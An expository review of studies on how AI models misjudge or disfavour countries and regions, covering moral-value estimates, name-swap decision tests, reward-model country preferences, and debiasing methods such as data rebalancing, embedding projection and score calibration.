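Models' estimates of people's moral values can be checked against surveys, unlike their answers to questions like "Who is smarter?" *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The survey asked about care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity, according to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026). GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had to predict how the average person in each country would answer the same questions on the same 1-to-5 scale. Zewail and colleagues asked each question ten times, which produced 103,680 responses, and ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

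They measured the overall error for a country as a distance:

d = √Σ (estimated mean − survey mean)²

where the sum runs over the six values. The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Because squaring removes the sign, they also compared the estimates with the survey directly. The models tended to overestimate moral concern in the United States, Canada and Australia and underestimate it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

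The error persisted with prompts in local languages, in a test with 4,666 new participants in nine countries where English is not the main language. It also appeared in data from 63 countries, using a questionnaire based on a different theory of morality.

An underestimate here means that a model predicts weaker support for moral principles than people express. It doesn't mean that the model rates those people as immoral, as it might in the study by Manvi and colleagues. The models also underestimated concern with purity in most countries, particularly less Westernised ones. This is surprising if news stereotypes are the cause, because Western reports on the Middle East often stress religious conservatism. A model that had learned that stereotype should overestimate concern with purity in Morocco.

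Part of the gap could come from the surveys. Zewail and colleagues recruited their main sample online and adjusted for age and sex, but respondents may still be more educated and internationally connected than their country's population. People in some countries may also choose the top of a rating scale more readily, whatever the question. A model that did not account for this habit would underestimate every value in those countries.

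*EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey in 55 countries and also found closer agreement in Western regions. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested one model in several languages and found that its moral judgements matched survey answers best in rich, Western ("WEIRD") countries. These results concern accuracy, and a model can be inaccurate about a country without portraying it unfavourably.

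Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, attributes the errors to biased data and to the way developers make chatbots "appropriate", so training text and human feedback are both possible causes. The team also looked at press freedom, and Atari says models may estimate values more accurately in countries with a freer press. This is the closest the study comes to testing the role of news. But those countries also tend to be richer and to have more text online, and press freedom doesn't measure how foreign newspapers portray a country.

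### Wealth, amount of text and tone

Differences in wealth could explain many of these results. Manvi and colleagues found that infant mortality predicted the sensitive ratings better than population density, built-up area or night-time light did. The models also rated infant mortality itself fairly accurately. When a question has no real answer, a model may rely on what it has learned about living standards. Kerche and colleagues call this proxy bias, meaning that something measurable takes the place of something that isn't. A model could learn this bias from development statistics as easily as from news reports of famine.

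Wealth can't fully explain the rankings, though. When Kerche and colleagues asked language models where people are more "artsy" and where the bread is better, Brunei and the Marshall Islands ranked lowest. Brunei is rich and peaceful, so neither poverty nor war reporting explains its position. But it is also small, and presumably little English text covers its art or bread. Kerche and colleagues call this availability bias. Forced-choice questions don't allow "don't know" as an answer, so a low ranking can reflect a lack of information rather than a low opinion.

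Kerche and colleagues make their most direct claims about media when discussing Costa Rica and North Korea. They attribute Costa Rica's first place for vibes to travel writing and social media that repeat the slogan "pura vida", and North Korea's last place to accounts of famine and repression. Both explanations are plausible, and wealth alone probably doesn't explain Costa Rica's rank, since it isn't among the richest countries. But the researchers say in a note that their account is interpretive, and they did not correlate the rankings with other measures. Famine and repression in North Korea are also real, so its low rank doesn't show that the press portrayed it unfairly.

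The three explanations are hard to separate because poor countries often have little English text about them, much of it bad news. Researchers could make progress by extending Köksal and colleagues' analysis of BERT's training text to a newer model whose training data is public. To the number and tone of the sentences about each country, they would add its income, and fit

rating = b₀ + b₁ × log(sentences) + b₂ × income + b₃ × tone

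If tone still predicted the rating among countries with similar incomes and amounts of text, there would be a stronger case that source media influence the ratings. Measuring the tone of news sites separately would show whether journalism contributed more than the rest of the web.

### Do forced ratings predict ordinary decisions?

Kayser-Bril acknowledges that hardly anyone will ask a language model to list Europe's most intelligent cities. But he worries that companies and public bodies probably use such models to rank CVs or grant proposals, where a city's name could help or hurt an applicant. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) notes that most earlier studies covered only one kind of bias, so it is unclear whether models' stereotypes match their decisions.

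Berlincioni, Cultrera and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt and Prejudice*, tested models' decisions by adding first names to short moral scenarios, much as others had swapped names in tweets. "I robbed the woman" became "Sam says: I robbed the woman", and the model had to give a yes-or-no verdict. They used more than 300 names in seven groups and sent about 30 million queries to small versions of Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral. They also wrote roughly 50 practical scenarios, some about jobs, such as whether an applicant should become an airline pilot.

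The table shows the percentage of favourable answers. In the justice scenarios, the model judges whether a claim about fairness or what someone deserves is acceptable, and in the duty scenarios, it judges whether a statement about someone's obligations is reasonable.

| Names | Justice, Llama 3 | Duty, Qwen | Jobs, Llama 3 | Jobs, Qwen | Jobs, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 59.0 | 55.8 | 30.7 | 79.3 | 88.5 |
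| African-American | 59.5 | 57.6 | 22.4 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Anglo | 61.1 | 54.5 | 30.0 | 87.1 | 95.6 |
| Arab | 59.1 | 56.1 | 28.9 | 86.1 | 93.7 |
| Asian | 59.4 | 56.9 | 35.2 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| European | 61.4 | 58.3 | 34.2 | 86.1 | 95.5 |
| Hispanic | 61.0 | 57.9 | 34.9 | 85.1 | 94.0 |

In the justice scenarios, Llama 3 approved of people with European names 2.4 percentage points more often than of people with African names. The gap between women's and men's names was slightly larger, at 2.7 points. Qwen's largest gap in the duty scenarios was 3.9 points, but Anglo names scored lowest there, so a simple preference for the West can't explain the gap.

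The gaps for jobs are larger. Qwen gave favourable answers for African names about 8 points less often than for Anglo names, and Mistral 7 points less often, while Llama 3 gave them slightly more often. Llama 3's widest gap, 12.9 points, is between Asian and African-American names, so it partly concerns Americans rather than a foreign place. There are so few job scenarios that a handful could account for much of any gap.

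*Prompt and Prejudice* states that African and African-American names have consistently lower success rates across all models. But in its own table for the practical scenarios that aren't about jobs, Mistral gave African names the highest score, 58.2%, and Anglo names the lowest, 50.0%. Scores for those scenarios are also hard to interpret, because a "yes" helps someone who wants to adopt a child but hurts someone accused of theft.

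Berlincioni and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a vision-language model, on the same scenarios, using portraits of people from each group generated by Stable Diffusion. For jobs, LLaVA gave favourable answers for 47.1% of the American portraits and 32.5% of the Arab ones. Stable Diffusion may have added its own stereotypes, for instance through clothing, so the gap could reflect both models.

No model in these studies made both the forced ratings and the practical decisions, but a comparison of two related models suggests that one is a poor guide to the other. Llama 2 had one of the lowest bias scores in the ratings by Manvi and colleagues, while its successor, Llama 3, showed the widest gap in the text-only job scenarios. The comparison is weak because the models also differ in size, but it gives no reason to accept a low bias score as proof that a model will treat applicants equally.

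Advice is a more natural task, because users do ask models to compare places. In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score universities, cities to move to and travel destinations. Each prompt contained three options, and the researchers changed only one of them. They repeated the test in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and German.

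Places often scored higher in their own language. For example, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 out of 10 in English and 10 in Chinese, and its Chinese answer played down the university's disadvantages. GPT-4 and Sonnet showed less bias towards English-speaking countries than GPT-3.5, but differences between languages remained. Asking a model to reason step by step did not always narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them. These results are consistent with a model learning different views of a place from text in different languages. They don't show that news is the source, since university websites and student forums also differ by language.

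The unbiased answer is also not always clear. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked models to price a 60-minute delay in different countries and compared the answers with national income. For one prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave $25 for most countries, so the study counted 98.1% of African countries as overvalued. Manvi and colleagues would regard equal answers as ideal, at least for a sensitive topic. Researchers have to decide whether answers should follow local incomes or be the same for everyone before they call a gap a bias.

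### Country preferences in reward models

Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training. People, or another AI model, first compare possible answers to a prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. A reward model that favours some countries could pass this preference on to the language model.

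In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested the reward model behind Starling, an open chatbot. They collected 554 questions about countries from the web forum Reddit and turned each into an answer with a blank, such as "___ has the best flag, in my opinion". They filled the blank with each of 181 countries and ranked the countries by reward, reversing the order for questions about something bad. They then averaged each country's ranks across the questions.

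For 21 countries, they compared the result with Gallup polls of about 1,000 American adults. The rank correlation was 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll. Among the countries covered by both polls, Britain, Canada, Japan and France took the top four places in the ranking, and North Korea came last. India came fifth, close to its position in the polls, although it is much poorer than the top four. India's place in the ranking therefore fits American opinion better than it fits wealth.

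Ryan and colleagues report that the reward model rated 99.4% of the 180 other countries below the United States. The one exception was Morocco, which ranked first overall. Slovenia and New Zealand followed the United States, and Western Sahara, North Korea, Turkmenistan and the Central African Republic ranked lowest. The polls cover only well-known countries, so the high correlations leave out most of the list.

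The match with American opinion also doesn't show where the reward model's preferences came from. Americans learn about Iraq and Afghanistan largely from the news, and models learn from both the news and what Americans write online. Human raters are a less likely direct source, because Starling's preference data contained judgements by GPT-4. The reward model may have acquired American preferences from those judgements or in pretraining.

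Starling's chatbot did not appear to adopt the reward model's preferences. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again, this time by the probability each language model assigned to the completed answers. Starling's ranking resembled those of other chatbots built on the same base model, Mistral, and had little in common with its reward model's. Ryan and colleagues conclude that pretraining determines such preferences when the later training contains no similar questions. The comparison isn't exact, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common the country's name is, whereas a reward is meant to measure quality.

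Later training did change whose opinions the chatbots shared. On questions from international surveys, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans before this training and 3.5 points less afterwards. Ryan and colleagues found similar shifts towards American opinion in the other chatbots. For Llama 2, they could not tell how much of the shift came from human feedback and how much from earlier training on example answers, because Meta had not released the intermediate version. Sharing Americans' opinions is different from rating other countries poorly, but the shifts show that developers can change a model's outlook after pretraining.

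Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, asked reward models to pick the best of four answers to questions about ten cultures. Most of the models relied more on surface features, such as explicit cultural labels, than on the substance of an answer. Accuracy was generally better in languages with more training data, but the results don't simply favour the West. The best model overall scored 83.4% in German, 71.5% in English and 69.9% in Arabic.

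Researchers disagree about where reward models get their biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama differ systematically in their values from those built on Gemma, and traced the differences to the base models. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested how small changes to the opening of a prompt affect reward models' preferences. Base models differed before training on preference data, but their preferences became similar afterwards, so the study attributes the bias mainly to that training. Neither result concerns countries.

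Both can be right if preference data overrides pretraining only on matters it covers, much as labelled comments did for toxicity classifiers. Few people who compare chatbot answers are likely to judge statements about Turkmenistan or the Central African Republic. A reward model probably keeps most of what it learned about such countries from the web, including the news, unless its developers add comparisons that mention them.

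## What debiasing removes and what it leaves

Developers can try to debias a scorer by changing its training data, its embedding or its final scores. Researchers have tested most of these methods on bias about gender or ethnicity, and very few on bias about places.

### Rebalancing pictures and captions

If training captions mention nurses mostly alongside women, a developer can drop some of those pairs until the link disappears from the data. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested this on more than 150 CLIP-style models. Their algorithm gives every image-caption pair a weight q and looks for weights that satisfy two conditions:

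|average of q × (s − π)| ≤ ε

|average of q × (s − π) × y| ≤ ε

Here s is 1 if the pair shows a given group and 0 otherwise, π is the group's target share of the data, y is 1 if a label such as "nurse" applies, and ε is a small tolerance. The first condition corrects how often the group appears, and the two conditions together remove the correlation between the group and the label. Sampling pairs according to these weights discarded about 10% of the data.

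To measure the effect, they showed a model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a certain occupation. For the most biased occupation, most of the gap between how often the model picked each gender remained after debiasing. The gap fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on pictures of everyday scenes. On the first set, this means the model went from picking one gender about 69% of the time to about 65%.

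Balancing made models trained on lightly filtered data better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced this to the data they had removed, which contained many pictures of people. With better-filtered data and a newer training method, both abilities improved slightly.

The timing of debiasing also matters. If a model favours "man" over "woman" for pictures that show neither, a short final period of training on balanced data largely corrects this. Links between gender and occupation fade only gradually, in proportion to how long the model trains on balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start, because a short period of extra training would not remove these links from a finished model.

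They did not test places, but the same algorithm could make war captions as common for Norway as for Iraq. This would probably remove much more than 10% of the data. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of Iraq, 400 of which show war, and 10,000 of Norway, 200 of which show war. Dropping only war pictures until Iraq matched Norway's 2% would leave 12 of the 400. Raising Norway to Iraq's 40% instead would mean dropping 9,500 of Norway's peaceful pictures. Collecting more pictures of ordinary life in Iraq would avoid this loss.

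The developer would also need to know where each picture comes from. The method in *Where Do Images Come From?* could supply many of these labels, but more than half of the English captions in that study don't mention a place. A model could also learn the link indirectly, from features such as deserts or minarets. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of indirect learning for gender by also balancing related items, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the general preference for one gender but made the correction for occupations less effective, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

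### Keeping captions in other languages

Instead of removing pictures, a developer can stop discarding those with non-English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained one group of models only on image-caption pairs with English captions and another on pairs from all languages, with the captions machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion pairs during training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

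| Test | English captions only | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects around the world (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Everyday objects from six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| Standard object test (ImageNet) | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Finding the caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3 | 54.0 |
| Finding the picture for a caption (COCO) | 42.9 | 37.8 |
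| Naming a picture's country after 25 examples per country (GeoDE) | 23.2 | 36.5 |

The models trained on all languages did better on the first three tests and worse on the standard ones, whose pictures are mostly Western. On Dollar Street, the English-only models recognised 29.9% of objects in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest. Training on all languages narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose for Africa and South America and fell for North America and Europe.

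Pouget and colleagues avoided the loss on ImageNet by training on all languages first and finishing with English captions. Accuracy on landmarks was then just over 45.5%, so this compromise kept only about a third of the gain.

These improvements are in recognition, and the study does not address social bias. They could still help a scorer in some cases. An English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower, and a model that makes fewer such mistakes is less likely to judge a scene by the wrong place. Captions by residents may also describe ordinary life more often than captions by foreign reporters do.

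But the last row of the table shows that models trained on all languages represent a picture's country much more clearly, so a scorer that penalises a country could apply the penalty more consistently. Fitting the same moral scorer to both groups of models and comparing the scores of identical household objects would show whether the gap between countries had grown or shrunk.

### Replacing the word embeddings

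Robyn Speer's sentiment classifier is a simple case in which changing the embeddings reduced bias. In *How to make a racist AI without really trying* (2017), a ConceptNet blog post, Speer trained the classifier to tell positive words from negative ones by their GloVe embeddings, which had been trained on web pages. The words came from a published list, and the classifier was right for 95% of those held back for testing. A sentence's score was the average of its words' scores, with positive numbers for positive sentiment.

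"Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04. The same sentence scored 1.41 with "Chinese" and 0.39 with "Mexican". The software splits each sentence into six words and averages their scores, so "Mexican" alone must have scored about 9.9 points below "Italian", the same gap as between "world-famous" and "imaginary". Speer had noticed the same problem with real restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason. Adding 800 neutral words to the training list made little difference.

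Speer then tried two other sets of embeddings. One was Word2Vec, trained on Google News, and the other was Speer's own ConceptNet Numberbatch, which draws on several sources and includes a step that removes some ethnic and gender associations. To compare them, Speer scored lists of typically White, Black, Hispanic and Muslim first names and calculated F, the variation between the groups divided by the variation within them.

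Speer did not publish new scores for the food sentences, so it is unclear whether that gap closed. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, give better evidence about places. They trained a similar classifier on the same word list and had it estimate how likely each of a set of national-origin words was to be negative. They divided each probability by the total to get shares pᵢ, then measured how unequal the shares of the t words were:

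inequality = Σ pᵢ × log(t × pᵢ)

This is zero if all nationalities get the same probability.

| Embeddings | Accuracy on sentiment words | F for first names | Inequality between nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (web pages) | 95.0% | 13.0 | 0.62 |
| Word2Vec (Google News) | 94.3% | 15.6 | 0.19 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 | 0.01 |

Numberbatch greatly reduced both kinds of bias. However, the inequality measure can exaggerate or hide practical differences because it depends only on relative sizes. For example, probabilities of 1% and 3% give the same result as 20% and 60%.

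The embeddings trained on news were the most biased for first names but less biased than GloVe for nationalities. News text is therefore not consistently worse than general web text, although the two sets of embeddings also differ in training method.

Accuracy rose with Numberbatch, so Speer concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But Numberbatch also contains information that the other two embeddings lack, so the comparison doesn't show what debiasing did by itself. Better embeddings also help only if people use them, and Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* reports strong food biases in a later sentiment model that was downloaded more than 3.7 million times in a month.

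### Two repairs for BERT

Ahn and Oh found that BERT linked different countries with the word "enemy" in different languages, and they tried two ways to reduce this bias. The first was to replace a model trained on a single language with multilingual BERT, in the hope that the prejudices of different languages would offset each other. The second, which they called alignment, was to rotate a model's embeddings to match those of the English model, which had the lowest bias of the six they tested. They used translated sentence pairs to find the best rotation.

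They measured bias by having a model fill in the country in sentences about people with various occupations or legal statuses:

bias = average over sentences of Var[log(P(country | sentence) / P(country | sentence without the attribute))]

The variance is over 30 countries and is zero if mentioning the attribute changes every country's probability by the same factor. Alignment needs some extra training on text in the original language, so the table also shows the effect of that training alone.

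| Language | Original BERT | Multilingual BERT | Multilingual, extra training | Original, extra training | Original, extra training and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.62 | – |
| German | 5.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 5.60 | 3.99 |
| Spanish | 12.37 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 10.60 | 9.89 |
| Turkish | 8.33 | 10.64 | 3.05 | 3.74 | 2.98 |
| Korean | 15.29 | 392.89 | 261.24 | 7.00 | 5.62 |
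| Chinese | 65.41 | 208.29 | 21.72 | 44.42 | 43.69 |

Multilingual BERT worked very well for German and Spanish. It made the scores for Korean, Turkish and Chinese worse until it had extra training, and the Korean score remained far worse even then. That score, a variance of 393, probably reflects a malfunction more than prejudice. It means that probabilities typically change by a factor of several hundred million, which suggests that the model handles country names in Korean badly.

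Alignment lowered the score in all five languages, but about 86% of the total improvement in Korean came from extra training. Even a random rotation lowered the scores, and in Chinese it lowered the score slightly more than the proper rotation did. In Spanish, a simpler method easily beat alignment. Swapping country names in the extra training text, so that every country appeared in the same contexts, reduced the score to 2.27.

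How much alignment lowers performance depends on the comparison. When a model had to find names in text, alignment changed its score by less than one point in every language. But Ahn and Oh had to keep BERT's weights fixed to preserve the alignment, and models with fixed weights scored 12 to 28 points lower than models they could train fully. Even when average bias falls, a different country can replace the one the model used to link most strongly with a bad trait. Ahn and Oh do not report remeasuring their toxicity classifier's false alarms for Afghanistan or Iraq after either repair.

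### Deleting a direction from the embedding

Projection removes a chosen piece of information from embeddings without retraining the model. If d is a direction of length 1 that represents a place, the repaired version of an embedding v is

v' = v − (v·d)d

The dot product v·d measures how far v points along d, and the formula subtracts exactly that part.

Suppose two photographs of the same kind of kitchen have the embeddings (1.6, 1.8) in country A and (1, 1) in country B. They differ by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so this can serve as d. For A, v·d = 0.96 + 1.44 = 2.4, and

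v' = (1.6, 1.8) − 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

For B, v·d = 1.4, and the result is also (0.16, −0.12). If a scorer computes 3 − 0.5 × the first number, A scores 2.2 and B scores 2.5 before projection, and both score 2.92 afterwards. Projection removes the gap but also raises both scores, so the developer should refit the scorer.

The repair depends heavily on where d comes from. Suppose a developer calculates it from a news archive in which 40% of A's photographs and 10% of B's show conflict. To keep the example simple, let each embedding contain only two numbers, one that is 1 for conflict and one that is 1 for country A. The scorer is

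score = 3.2 − 1.2 × conflict − 0.1 × A

The average embeddings of the two countries differ by (0.3, 1). Projecting out that direction makes the averages identical, so every linear scorer will give both countries the same average score. In terms of the original numbers, however, the scorer has become

score = 3.2 − 1.07 × conflict + 0.32 × A

After removing the direction d, an ordinary kitchen in A scores 0.32 higher than the same kitchen in B, where before it scored 0.1 lower. The direction contained a difference in subject as well as place, and removing it equalised the average scores by favouring A. Calculating d from photographs of the same subjects in A and B avoids this.

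Removing one direction isn't enough when there are many places. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the place from the embedding, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats. Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicFairFace*, applied this method to differences within India. They collected 7,200 faces, 200 from each of India's 36 states and territories, and found that for the query "Indian person", CLIP-type models returned mostly faces from a few places, such as Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu.

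After projection, the variance between states in how well their faces matched the phrase fell by about 37%, and accuracy on standard tests fell by under 1.5% on average. The detailed results cast doubt on the 37% figure. Five of the listed reductions exceed 300%, but variance can't fall by more than 100%. For nine of the eleven models, the reductions for "Indian person" and "Indian male" also add up to exactly 100%, so one column may show the variance that remained rather than the reduction. The accuracy figures look more dependable. For example, one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 68.3% on ImageNet before projection and 68.1% after it.

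*IndicFairFace* concerns whose faces count as Indian and doesn't measure whether a model rates some states as worse than others. A brief search of work on vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 found no other debiasing test on geography and none on a moral or safety scorer. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) is about gender, and it reports that debiasing only CLIP's image network closed the model's gender gap on one test, while the text network was the main source of bias in PaliGemma 2, a Google model. A developer would therefore have to check both networks in a scorer that adds image and caption embeddings. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) uses projection for a different purpose, to stop models from describing things that aren't in a picture.

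### Information that survives the deletion

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argue in *Lipstick on a Pig* that projection mostly hides bias. They examined word embeddings from which other researchers had removed the gender direction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words.

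A program sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias into two groups, using only their embeddings. The groups matched the words' original bias with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after, when chance would give about 50%. After debiasing, a classifier trained on 1,000 biased words could still predict the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. Another method tries to confine gender to one number in each embedding during training so that users can drop that number. It removed less of the bias on this second test, where the classifier was still 96.5% accurate.

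The same could easily happen with places. Debiasing might remove the direction for "Nigeria" from a model but leave its embeddings for Lagos, Nigerian names and a certain style of roof close together. A moral scorer trained on rated photographs could then relearn the penalty from the roofs if some of the photographs show them in unpleasant scenes.

But information that a classifier can recover doesn't necessarily affect a score. Gonen and Goldberg used a classifier that can detect complicated patterns, while a ridge regression only computes a weighted sum. If two countries' photographs of the same subjects have the same average embedding, any linear scorer will give them the same average score, even if a nonlinear classifier could still tell the countries apart. Speer's debiasing step builds on the same projection method that Gonen and Goldberg criticise, yet the differences between names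 in the finished classifier were much smaller. Gonen and Goldberg's result is therefore a good reason to test the repaired scorer itself, with place cues that the developer didn't use to choose d.

### Repairs that later training undoes

A repair can also work on the embedding and fail to reach the final task. Steed and colleagues removed gender directions from RoBERTa's word embeddings with a version of projection that has an adjustable strength γ:

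h' = h − γ Σ (h·vⱼ)vⱼ

where h is a word's embedding and the vⱼ are the directions to remove. Standard projection has γ = 1. They then trained the model to guess people's occupations from online biographies. The repair reduced the link between pronouns and occupations in RoBERTa, but the finished classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even at γ = 50, its biases across occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of a classifier that had no repair.

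Changing the labelled examples didn't help much either. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed. They suggest that counts miss the contexts in which words appear. Balancing harmless and toxic comments about Afghanistan could fail for the same reason if the harmless ones still mention bombs.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they conclude that reducing bias in a model before others fine-tune it is promising, though challenges remain. They reduce the bias through a round of training, which may have a more lasting effect than changing the word embeddings alone.

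Ghate and colleagues point out that the earlier failures involved models that were trained further on a task. They found that bias in image models' embeddings carries over strongly without further training. A moral scorer like Zhu and colleagues' is close to this case, because CLIP stays fixed. Projection should therefore work better there than it did for Steed and colleagues. The regression could still relearn a penalty from any cues that remain, but this is less likely with only a few thousand photographs, few of them from any one country.

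### Adjusting the scores

An operator who can't change a model can still adjust its output, and the crudest adjustment treats every place alike. In 2017 Speer tried the food sentences on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. The ConceptNet blog's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* reports that Perspective rated the Italian food sentence 9% likely to be toxic and the Mexican one 29%. By April 2018, Perspective's online demonstration gave lower scores to all text and labelled anything below a certain score "not toxic", although the model was fundamentally the same. Such a cut-off can clear both sentences, but a comment about Mexican food would still need less rudeness to reach it than one about Italian food.

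Separate thresholds for each place could correct this. For example, an operator could raise the score required to flag comments about Afghanistan until Ahn and Oh's classifier wrongly flags only 3% of the harmless ones, as it does for France. But more of the abusive comments about Afghans would then stay online.

Calibration changes the scores instead of the threshold. The operator has people rate a sample from each place, calculates how far the model's scores fall below those ratings on average, and adds that amount to every score from that place. The average scores of two places can still differ afterward, because people may give lower ratings to photographs from a place where more of them show war.

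A single correction per place works only if the error is the same for every subject. Suppose a scorer rates everyday scenes in place A 0.2 too low and conflict scenes correctly, and 60% of A's photographs show everyday scenes. Adding the average error, 0.12, to every score leaves everyday scenes 0.08 too low and makes conflict scenes 0.12 too high. Correcting each subject separately would fix this but requires ratings for every combination of place and subject.

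Both methods require the operator to know three things:

- The operator must know the place of every item. For a comment, this could mean the country it mentions or the country its author lives in, and many items give no clue to either.
- The operator needs human judgements that don't contain the same bias. Raters who mark down unpaved streets would make the scorer's error look correct.
- The operator needs enough of these judgements. Measuring a false positive rate of 3% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,160 harmless items, or some 220,000 for 190 countries.

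If comments about one country really are toxic more often, applying the same threshold everywhere will usually produce different error rates for different countries, even when a given score means the same probability of toxicity in each. The operator then has to choose between keeping the meaning of scores consistent across countries and giving harmless comments the same chance of being removed.

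Speer suggests a more direct adjustment for classifiers that add up word scores, in which a person goes through the words and sets the sentiment of those that should be neutral to zero. This could stop "Mexican" from lowering a restaurant's score without anyone having to know where the restaurant is. An image scorer has no comparable list to edit, because a photograph isn't divided into words.

### When the place should matter

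A scorer that has no information about places will judge some content less accurately. It couldn't treat "Go back to Mexico" differently from "Go back to Switzerland". Some of the local slurs that Perspective missed are harmless words elsewhere, so a classifier needs information about the country to catch them. A swastika on a doorway in India is usually a Hindu, Buddhist or Jain symbol, but on a synagogue wall in Germany it is a threat. A scorer that couldn't distinguish India from Germany would be more likely to flag harmless pictures and miss threatening ones.

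Rebalancing the training data may avoid some of this damage. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that a model that ignored gender could no longer tell "father" from "mother" in a caption. Their balanced models recognised men and women about as well as before but linked them less strongly with occupations. Rebalancing could in principle weaken a model's link between Kabul and violence without removing its knowledge of where Kabul is. Projection is less selective because it removes the direction for a place from every judgement that uses the embedding.

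Developers could instead leave the embedding alone and constrain the scorer only where place shouldn't matter. They could add pairs of examples, such as bus queues in Nairobi and Cleveland, and penalise the regression for scoring them differently. They would leave out cases like the swastika, whose meaning depends on place. Someone has to choose the pairs, and people from the places concerned are more likely to notice when a symbol or phrase has a local meaning.

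### Gaps that come from the pictures

None of these repairs removes a composition effect, which is a difference in scores that comes from what the photographs show. Rebalancing CLIP's training data, for example, doesn't add missing photographs of weddings or school concerts to a newspaper's archive. Closing that gap requires different material, such as pictures from local newspapers, or comparing photographs of the same subject, such as classrooms with classrooms and funerals with funerals.

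For this reason, a regional average is a poor test of whether a repair has worked. A developer who judged projection by the average would prefer a version that gives kitchens in country A an undeserved bonus of 0.32 to one that scores all kitchens equally. A better test would score matched everyday scenes from each place and check that the gap between them has closed. It would also compare the scores of conflict photographs with human ratings, to check that the repaired scorer still detects massacres in every country.
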